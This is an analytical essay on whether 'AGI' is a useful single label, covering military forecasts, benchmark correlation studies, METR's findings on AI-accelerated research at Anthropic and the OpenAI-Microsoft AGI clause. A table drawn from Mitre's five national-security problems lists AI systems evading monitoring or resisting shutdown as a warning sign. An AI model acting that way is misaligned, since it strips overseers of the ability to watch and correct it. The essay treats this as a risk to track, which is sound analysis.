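Ding and Dafoe conclude that AI will favour armed forces that can draw on a wide base of AI engineers, more than those with a few star researchers. Other scholars, including Horowitz in one of his scenarios, had suggested that commercial AI would spread quickly and narrow the gap between leading and lagging forces. Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s. If AI follows electricity's timetable, the slow period could last until around the 2050s.

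That date is only a rough guide because it comes from one historical case, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that adoption may be getting faster. Many of their dates for widespread military use also fall just before or during a world war, so the delay may partly reflect how long it took for a large war to start.

A slow transformation can also include sudden effects. Radio affected the outcome at Tannenberg long before armed forces had finished electrifying. Ukraine's drones may be a similar case, since they changed the fighting while most military use of AI was still immature. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides the larger change, a military revolution, into four parts: new technology, new military systems, new ways of operating and changes in organisation. It judged AI unlikely to fundamentally reshape military affairs by that standard, but someone could accept this and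 still expect AI to decide a battle.

### Five problems with different warning signs

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) lists the opposite possibility, a single decisive weapon, as its first problem. Mitre, a RAND vice president, presented the five problems to a US Senate subcommittee, drawing on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers.

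The left column lists his problems. The right column suggests where evidence of each might first appear.

| Problem | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|
| AGI suddenly produces a decisive "wonder weapon" | A model breaks into well-defended networks in tests, or a secret weapons programme grows quickly |
| AGI gradually shifts the balance of national power | One country's industrial output and military adoption of AI rise faster than its rivals' |
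| Non-experts become able to make weapons of mass destruction | Novices using a model complete difficult laboratory steps in controlled trials |
| AI systems act as independent agents | Systems evade monitoring or resist being shut down |
| The pursuit of AGI makes states less stable | Governments sabotage rival projects or put forces on alert |

The signs of military effects would appear at different times and to different people. Economists could track a gradual shift in power through public statistics over many years, while outsiders might get no warning of a secret weapon. Instability could come before AGI, because governments react to what they expect a rival to build.

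A single figure for "AGI risk" would also hide conflicts between the remedies. In a talk reported in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre warned that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, a government that rushed to build a decisive weapon before its rivals would reduce its exposure to the first problem but worsen the last.

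### Nuclear deterrence as three forecasts

RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* lists AI's effects on offence and defence, escalation, and the stability of nuclear deterrence, and calls them interconnected. Even nuclear deterrence is too broad for one forecast, because it depends on a state's ability to retaliate after an attack, and AI might weaken that ability in at least three ways.

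Seawater blocks radar and nearly all radio signals, so navies search for submarines mostly by listening. AI could pick a faint sound out of the noise, but a navy would first have to place sensors across huge areas of ocean, power them and get their data ashore. To destroy a whole fleet, an attacker would also need weapons close enough to strike every submarine at about the same time.

If a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is only 35 per cent, assuming independent outcomes. One surviving submarine can carry dozens of warheads. Against a country with a single submarine on patrol, such as Britain, the chance would be 90 per cent. The same advance in detection could therefore threaten Britain long before it threatened the United States. Signs of progress would include large orders for undersea sensors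 and drones. Navies would respond with quieter submarines and decoys.

AI might help missile defences tell warheads from decoys and decide which interceptor should attack which target, but the defender would still need enough interceptors. To have an even chance of stopping all of 100 incoming warheads, it needs a 99.3 per cent chance of stopping each one. If each interceptor succeeds half the time, that takes eight per warhead, or 800 in total. If AI raised the success rate to 80 per cent, the defender would still need 400. Interceptors need factories, budgets and flight tests, so a build-up would probably be slow and fairly visible, and a rival could respond by building more warheads.

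An attacker might target command systems, either by stopping a launch order from reaching the missiles or by feeding false data into a warning system. This needs no new factories and could happen soon after AI became good enough at cyber operations. But the attacker would need access to secret and often isolated networks, and confidence that the attack would work the first time without a rehearsal on the real system. States also prepare for the loss of their leaders. British prime ministers, for example, write letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed.

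Outsiders would probably see no sign of such an attack in advance. The defending state might also create danger. If its leaders feared losing control of their weapons, they might let junior commanders launch them, or plan to launch on the first warning of attack. Either policy would make accidental war more likely even if the rival's cyber weapon did not exist.

The three forecasts interact. At the lower success rate, an attacker would need about 80 interceptors instead of 800 if it had already destroyed most of an enemy's weapons and only 16 warheads were left to intercept. A missile defence that would be hopeless by itself could therefore become useful if submarine detection improved.

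### The case that a general lead would be decisive

Such interactions are a reason to forecast a lead in general AI as a whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. On this view, it doesn't matter much which contest AI affects first, because a sufficiently general system would improve cyber operations, planning, intelligence and weapons design at about the same time.

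Modest gains could then multiply into a very large one. Five independent improvements of 20 per cent each, for example, combine to a factor of about 2.5. Success in one contest could also decide the others, since drones, sensors and command networks all run on software. A state with far better cyber weapons might disable an enemy's larger drone force before it took off.

Separate forecasts can understate the chance that one country will gain a commanding lead in several military contests at once. Suppose four specialists each give a country a 10 per cent chance of such a lead in a different contest. If the contests are independent, the chance of a lead in all four is 1 in 10,000. If all four depend entirely on who has the best general AI, it is 1 in 10. A planner who assumed independence would dismiss the most important outcome.

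General AI might also shorten the delays that Ding and Dafoe describe, by designing the related inventions and helping armed forces reorganise. The US government already acts as though general models matter for war. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) describes a feud in which the Pentagon, to stay ahead of competitors, insists on access to the most capable models, such as Anthropic's Claude, without guardrails.

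The argument is weakest on how long it takes to turn a lead in AI into military power. A state could use new cyber tools within weeks and might update the software of its existing drones within months. New aircraft and interceptors would take years, and an ocean-wide sensor network perhaps a decade or more. A one-year lead would therefore bring mostly cyber and planning advantages. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to spread too quickly for a lead to last. But if automated research made the leader's advantage grow each year, the lead might last long enough to build the slower weapons too.

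ChinaTalk's interview with Joshi and Horowitz considers whether adversaries might strike pre-emptively if they thought the United States was close to AGI. The leader in AI might also be a company that disagrees with its own government about how to use the technology, as Anthropic does with the Pentagon. Forecasting a decisive advantage therefore requires estimating how long the lead will last, who will control it and how long each kind of military power takes to build. Cyber weapons, aircraft, interceptors and undersea sensors each need a separate estimate of build time.

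## Whether AI capabilities advance together

Undersea sensors and cyber weapons take very different amounts of time to build, but both would rely on AI, as would automated offices and laboratories. If models that improve at one kind of work nearly always improve at the others, forecasters lose little by grouping these applications under one term. But the correlation would have to be very high, because in the worked example with five components, a correlation of 0.5 still left a gap of 67 percentage points between "any of" and "all of".

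Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Companies and independent testers have run hundreds of models on dozens of benchmarks, so researchers can check whether the same models lead on all of them.

### How researchers look for a common factor

The method comes from intelligence testing. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed this to a single general factor.

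To look for such a factor in AI, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale the columns to have the same average and spread, then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. The correlation is close to 1 if the models that lead on one benchmark also lead on the other, and close to 0 if the two sets of scores are unrelated. Finally, they use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for the most variation between models. If this sum, the first principal component, accounts for nearly all the variation, one number per model can summarize the whole table.

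In the simplest case, all n benchmarks have the same correlation r with one another, and the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n.

For twelve benchmarks, the share is 8 per cent when r is 0, 54 per cent when r is 0.5, and 100 per cent when r is 1.

Factor analysis is similar to this technique but analyzes only the variation that benchmarks share. To decide how many factors are real, researchers often generate random tables of the same size and keep only the factors that are larger than those found in the random tables.

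### What the benchmark studies found

The newest of these studies, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), used scores that the testing company Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. Its main sample had 96 configurations, each a model at one setting for how much it reasons, with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation, close to the 81 per cent that the formula gives. Only one factor was larger than chance would produce.

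Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work. If skill at such work were separate from skill at exams, these four should have formed their own factor, but they did not under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. Zhu then withheld each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average explained 77 per cent of the variation in the withheld scores, and a version with three factors explained 81 per cent. Some structure exists beyond general ability, but it adds little to the predictions for these tasks. The test was fairly easy because the eleven benchmarks still included the other three that imitate paid work.

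Earlier analyses that also found one dominant dimension include *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
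| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |

These shares are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different models and benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores. The highest share comes from the smallest table. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports an exception to the general pattern, a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, although few models had taken both.

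The number of factors researchers find depends partly on their rule for keeping them. Zhu cites one team that found three factors in 29 models and another that used a looser rule and found eight in 60 models. Someone who wants to show that AI has one ability, or many, therefore has some room to choose a rule that favors that conclusion.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt to put general ability on a single scale. Few benchmarks are useful for long, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. Epoch AI therefore links 39 benchmarks into one scale, using models tested on more than one of them.

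Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula. A model m has a capability C, and a benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73 per cent, and one 20 points above it 88 per cent. With a steeper slope of 0.3, a model only 10 points above the difficulty should score 95 per cent, so scores on that benchmark soon stop distinguishing good models from better ones. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

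The formula gives each model only one capability, so the index assumes a general factor. The evidence for this assumption is that the predictions fit well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that real models depend on a range of skills, and one model may lead in programming and another in understanding images.

Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for single subjects. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that most generations of Anthropic's Claude models were better at software than their general scores implied and worse at mathematics, though the gap in mathematics had shrunk to within a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The subject indexes can't show whether mathematics and software improve at the same pace, because Epoch AI scales them to rise at the same overall rate as the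 general index, which removes any long-run difference.

### Why models improve at many things at once

A common factor can have several causes, some of which would give a forecaster no reason to expect different developments to arrive together.

One reason AI benchmark scores correlate is that they all tend to rise over time. Almost any two things that improve over the years will correlate if the data cover enough years. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's tests, which include models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart would rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing the date trend cut the factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but this estimate is very uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from a small rise to a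 fall of 33 percentage points.

Two skills can also improve together but reach professional level many years apart. Suppose that AI's skill at plumbing follows the same path as its skill at programming, but twelve years later. Each new model beats the last at both, so rankings of the models by the two skills agree perfectly, yet AI matches professional plumbers twelve years after it matches professional programmers. The correlations in these studies therefore differ from the one in the five-component example, which concerned whether events happen by the same date.

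Zhu's twelve benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, finding facts in long documents, following instructions and computer-based work. Zhu left out the one benchmark with images because too few models had been tested on it. None of the twelve tests robotics or hands-on laboratory work, so a high correlation among them is no evidence about either.

Developers might also be training many separate skills at once. Epoch AI contrasts two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are independent and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

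Epoch AI's second component is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that score highly on it are good at multi-step work with software tools but weaker at vision and mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Whether AI capabilities will keep advancing together depends on why they do so now. If they share a common underlying ability, AI should also improve at tasks nobody has thought to train it on. But progress may be broad only because companies pay for it across many skills, in which case a skill with few customers or little training data could fall far behind.

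A change of pace shared by several measures may also mislead. According to Epoch AI, progress sped up on three of four measures, including the general index and METR's time horizons, apparently because of "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that these measures may share a flaw. People design and choose benchmarks with current models in mind, so two measures can change pace at the same time without a matching change in ability.

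### Differences in level and differences in rate

An AI system's capabilities are jagged when it does well on some tasks but poorly on others that people find no harder. This can mean that two skills are at different levels, or that they improve at different rates. If only the levels differ, the weaker skill reaches any given level a fixed time after the stronger one. If the weaker skill also improves more slowly, the delay grows.

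METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is the most useful comparison of AI capabilities across domains. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing it. METR first measured this for software and research tasks, then estimated it for other areas from nine existing benchmarks.

| Area | Time horizon in early 2025 | Time to double |
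|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Computer use differed mainly in level, not in rate of improvement. Closing a 50-fold gap takes between five and six doublings, or just under two years at four months per doubling, so METR described computer use as about two years behind. A forecaster who knows this can use one trend for both skills and add about two years for computer use.

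Self-driving improved at a different rate. Over five years, a quantity that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold, so the slower one does not trail the faster one by a fixed amount of time.

METR did not find stagnation in any area it examined, which supports the view that capabilities advance together. But it considered the individual estimates noisy, and some rest on guesses about how long people take to do the tasks. The data also date from early 2025 and cover areas in which AI is comparatively good. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly omit. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It adds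 that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in eight hours than to what an experienced employee who knows the firm could do.

AI's cyber skills have not improved at a steady rate. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, the older figure implies an eightfold increase and the newer one a 34-fold increase. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, though AISI does not know whether they mark a new, faster trend.

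Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in turning software flaws into working attacks. Meanwhile, the best score on the general index rose in a straight line from September 2024, by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so anyone who watched only that index could have missed the advance.

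Long-term memory, by contrast, did not improve with other abilities between GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) divided human intelligence into ten broad abilities worth ten percentage points each, and scored GPT-4 at 27 per cent and GPT-5 at 57 per cent. Mathematics rose from 4 points to the full 10, while the ability to store long-term memories stayed at zero. If AGI requires every ability, its date depends on progress in memory, so a total of 57 per cent doesn't mean that more than half the time needed to reach AGI had passed.

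Models released after GPT-5 still had trouble with this kind of learning. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test that uses a complex board game to see whether models improve with experience, and reported that they struggle to. GPT-6 Astra's gains on unfamiliar games suggest that at least part of this weakness is shrinking, but learning a game's rules within one session is easier than remembering a colleague's preferences for a year.

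### Laboratories and robots

Physical work is the hardest test for the idea of a general factor, because benchmarks rarely include it. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported the only large randomised trial in a biology laboratory. They asked 153 novices to attempt tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus from genetic material. Some could use language models, and the others had only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with models and 7 per cent of those without completed the central steps, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, so a modest benefit remains possible.

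The models in the trial date from mid-2025 and already did well on written biology tests. The trial is therefore good evidence that models can do well on tests before they are comparably useful in practice, but weak evidence about what a current model could add. Anthropic found a similar contrast when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its finding that 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria thought the task would be impossible within 16 hours without the model. Yet no team's plan ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged the model highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new.

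Until recently, robotics would have been another clear example of a skill that lagged behind others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1. The same upgrade raised the score on a programming benchmark from 56.3 to 69.9 per cent. If the two benchmarks had equal slopes in Epoch AI's formula, the gain in robotics would be about 2.7 times the gain in programming.

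Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists progress in robotics alongside software and physics. The company says the improvement extends to robotic tasks on which it never explicitly trained the model, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Anthropic also says Fable 5.2 outperformed most AI systems built specifically to control robots.

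If this result holds up, it is the best recent evidence for the deep world, since a general model would have gained a physical skill without special training. But outsiders can't easily check what the training data contained, and a simulated arm doesn't wear out or have to handle unfamiliar objects. The result also shows how quickly a lagging skill can catch up. A forecaster who had projected robotics from Fable 5.1 would have greatly underestimated the next version.

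### Why "AGI" worked better from a distance

The policy researcher Helen Toner argues that the word "AGI" is no longer useful because of jaggedness. She compares the term to a fuzzy cloud of related ideas with no single centre. When researchers began to use it in the early 2000s, each existing program did one thing, such as recognising postcodes or filtering spam. Every definition of AGI was far from being met, so the word indicated a clear direction even though people disagreed about the details.

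The term "AGI" would have continued to work if AI had improved smoothly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, because its definitions would then have come true at about the same time. Instead, Toner thinks the best systems now satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others, so the term brings different things to different listeners' minds. She cites serious claims from April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had already arrived, while other experts still thought it was a decade or more away.

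The dispute between Jensen Huang and Gary Marcus over whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI fits her account well. The definitions that Toner collects would send them to different evidence:

- The researcher François Chollet's definition requires efficient learning of skills outside the training data. Astra's 62.7 per cent on unfamiliar games supports the claim.
- One of OpenAI's definitions requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on a benchmark of business workflows, which is hard to reconcile with that standard.
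- Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, requires all human cognitive capabilities. Astra scored only 29.8 per cent on RoboDojo, though people could argue about how much of controlling a robot is cognitive.

None of these results is decisive, because benchmark percentages are not shares of human ability. But Huang and Marcus could accept all three scores and still disagree about whether Astra was AGI. Mowshowitz reports that two months later Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", applying the label while acknowledging that the model's abilities were uneven.

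Toner proposes that people name the milestone they mean and explain why it matters. Her examples are fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and AI that deserves moral consideration. She would keep the word "superintelligence" for now, because superintelligence is still far enough away for the word to indicate a direction. If her argument is right, that word will also become misleading as AI systems get closer to superintelligence, and one of her readers thought this had already begun.

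One could reply to her that confusion inside the cloud matters less if AI passes through it quickly, because AI would then meet the definitions within a short period. By her own dates, though, the confusion had lasted at least 19 months by November 2026. AI would get through the rest of the cloud faster only if something sped up the abilities that lag.

### Whether automated research would bring the dates together

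AI research done by AI is the most plausible reason capabilities would advance together. If AI systems speed up research, the next systems will be better and companies will be able to run more of them, which will speed up research again. Developments that would otherwise be spread over decades could then arrive within a few years. The same kind of loop produces explosive growth in some economic models.

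Suppose three developments need 5, 10 and 20 years of AI research at today's pace, so the first and last arrive 15 years apart. If research goes twice as fast, they arrive after 2.5, 5 and 10 years, and the gap shrinks to 7.5 years. If it goes ten times as fast, the gap is 18 months, and a single label for all three would do little harm. A moderate acceleration brings every date forward but still leaves the developments years apart.

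Faster research also doesn't speed up everything that AI progress depends on. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. The exact figure is 11.25, the product of yearly gains of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from investment and 3 from algorithms. If automated research made algorithms improve twice as fast, their yearly factor would rise from 3 to 9 and the total to about 34. On a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line, total progress would be only about 45 per cent faster, because hardware and investment would grow as before.

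### The evidence from inside the companies

Sarma and colleagues regard AI's contribution to AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. The best evidence so far comes from METR. Its researchers worked with internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and reported on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises their findings. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had earlier analysed Anthropic's published figures on its code. The measures give very different impressions of Anthropic.

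| Measure at Anthropic | Increase | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' own productivity, compared with working without AI | About 12-fold | Informal polls on Slack, the office chat service |
| Code merged per day in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2021–2024 | 8-fold | Coding is only part of research |
| Research output per person that this code implies | More than 2-fold | Assumes that the code is as good as before; some of Kwa's colleagues disagree |
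| Rate of improvement on benchmarks since October 2025, compared with earlier | 1.9-fold | Covers tasks that are easy to check |

The last row is the most relevant to dates, and it has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but is very uncertain about that figure. It also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but its view of the obstacles changed several times during the work and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

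OpenAI has said less that outsiders can check. The Indian Express reports that the company says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, which is a target rather than a measurement.

Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports an estimate of at least 1.5 in the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and about 1.7 in the document for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher partly because it includes unreleased models. Among released models, one can still argue that Mythos brought a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same, which is consistent with the straight line in Epoch AI's general index.

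METR gives other reasons for caution. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. People at Anthropic told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and seldom contributes by itself. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that, according to METR's findings, AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

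Readers also have to take much of the report on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Even so, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

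Observers disagree even about what the result means. A few days after METR's report, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not reach its threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. Mowshowitz rejects that decision, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company had already crossed the threshold.

AI has probably sped up research at one leading company, by a factor closer to two than to ten. In the example above, a speedup of that size leaves the last development 7.5 years behind the first. The speedup could grow, which would strengthen the case for a single label.

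### What faster research would not hurry

METR measured the acceleration with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which summarizes each model's capabilities in one number. A twofold rise in that number doesn't show that every skill is improving twice as fast. Skills that are quick and easy to test, such as programming and finding software flaws, probably benefit most, because an AI system can try thousands of solutions and check each one, which it can't do in nursing or management.

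Some developments also need things that research cannot supply, such as factories. If the last of the three developments in the example required five years of factory building after the research was complete, then with research ten times as fast it would arrive after seven years instead of two, 6.5 years after the first.

Robots face both kinds of limit. Better software might let existing machines do far more within months, as the RoboDojo scores suggest, but replacing millions of manual workers would still take millions of robots, along with the motors, batteries and factories to make them. Cotra therefore sets separate milestones for AI that takes over research and AI that takes over production. Adoption would still face the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, such as regulation and liability. AI could help with the paperwork, but it can't shorten a two-year clinical trial to a month.

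Cyber attacks face few of these limits, so rapid automation of research would tend to bring cyber capabilities forward by more than it would robots or economic growth. The gap between their arrival dates could then become a larger share of the waiting time.

Genewein and colleagues leave robotics and legal constraints out of their analysis, but they too doubt that human-level AI would transform society in a single step. They think that if progress keeps accelerating, a series of transformations is more likely, as AI produces breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another.

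## What the labels do in contracts, laws and diplomacy

If AI transforms society in several steps, it isn't obvious which one should trigger a contract or law that takes effect when "AGI" arrives. OpenAI and Microsoft had such a contract for almost seven years. It is the best-documented case of people making money depend on an umbrella term.

### How the AGI clause worked

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI planned to cover some of its large computing costs by licensing its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI.

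The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page document defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Lawyers could have argued for years about which work to count towards "most" and how to weigh it.

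Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI under its contract with Microsoft, Fortune (2025) reports. OpenAI stood to gain from that decision, because it could have declared AGI, or threatened to, to try to end Microsoft's rights or change their terms. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and reportedly worried about a premature declaration. OpenAI never declared AGI while the clause was in force, so its leverage came only from the possibility that it might.

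In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported a more concrete test for AGI. In the passage Willison quotes, a 2023 agreement said OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors. Those profits came to about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as a condition added to the charter's definition.

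Accountants can check whether a company has made $100 billion in profit, but that figure has little to do with how general its AI is. OpenAI might earn that much from a good advertising business, or it might build a system that matches people at every task and lose money on it. The word "ability" also means that someone would still have to judge whether a system that had not yet earned the money could do so. If OpenAI had to earn the money first, the wait could have been long. It did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, and at $20 billion a year from then on, it would have reached the total in 2033.

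The public evidence for the $100 billion figure is The Information's account of documents that OpenAI gave to investors. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023, since revealed in court evidence, that set a similar figure of $92 billion as Microsoft's own target for its investment. Meeting that target would not have triggered the clause.

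### How the companies wrote AGI out of the deal

The companies revised the terms in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. A declaration would also change less than before, because Microsoft could now use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any models built after AGI. A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue.

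| Date | How the companies would decide that AGI existed | What would then end |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI decides, using its charter's definition | Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's systems are able to generate about $100 billion in profit | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Exclusive rights, the revenue share, and research rights if they have not already expired in 2030 |
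| April 2026 | The announcement does not mention AGI | Payments end in 2030 and the licence in 2032, whatever the technology can do |

The panel took away OpenAI's power to decide alone, but its members would have had to apply the same vague definition. The Decoder noted that the companies had not disclosed the panel's members or criteria. Two months before the deal, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term". The companies did set measurable thresholds for computing power, which would apply to Microsoft's models if it used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before any declaration.

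A declaration would also have cost Microsoft less than before, because its licence now ran longer and it owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI. As a shareholder, it would have recovered part of the value of any payments OpenAI stopped making.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it existed were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later the two companies amended their deal again. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, subject to a total cap, would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026).

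Willison infers from that phrase that the clause no longer applies, and The Verge and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reached the same conclusion. They are probably right, though the amended contract is not public. The Information reported that the immediate trigger for the change was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared might breach their agreement. A dispute about AGI does not seem to have caused the change.

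The clause's one clear effect was therefore on the drafting. In October 2025 and again in April 2026, the companies tied decisions that had depended on AGI to dates and amounts instead. The claim that the clause soured the partnership is plausible but comes from anonymous accounts.

Both companies were lucky that the argument over whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI broke out in September 2026, five months after the last revision. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have put that argument before the panel, with Microsoft's revenue share at stake.

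### What participants advised in RAND's exercises

OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate over several weeks, but a government that hears a rival is close to AGI may feel it has less time. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how people responded to such news in Two Moonshots, an exercise that RAND ran six times.

Participants played a committee of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor. The group first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company asked for direct government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI. The group had to recommend a plan to the president. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, used the same committee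 format for a robot-uprising exercise.

The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how each defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that would help American AI companies but make a crisis with China harder to control.

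Participants disagreed about priorities as well as definitions, so two people who used the same definitions could still have ended up on opposite sides. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow its progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were prepared to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

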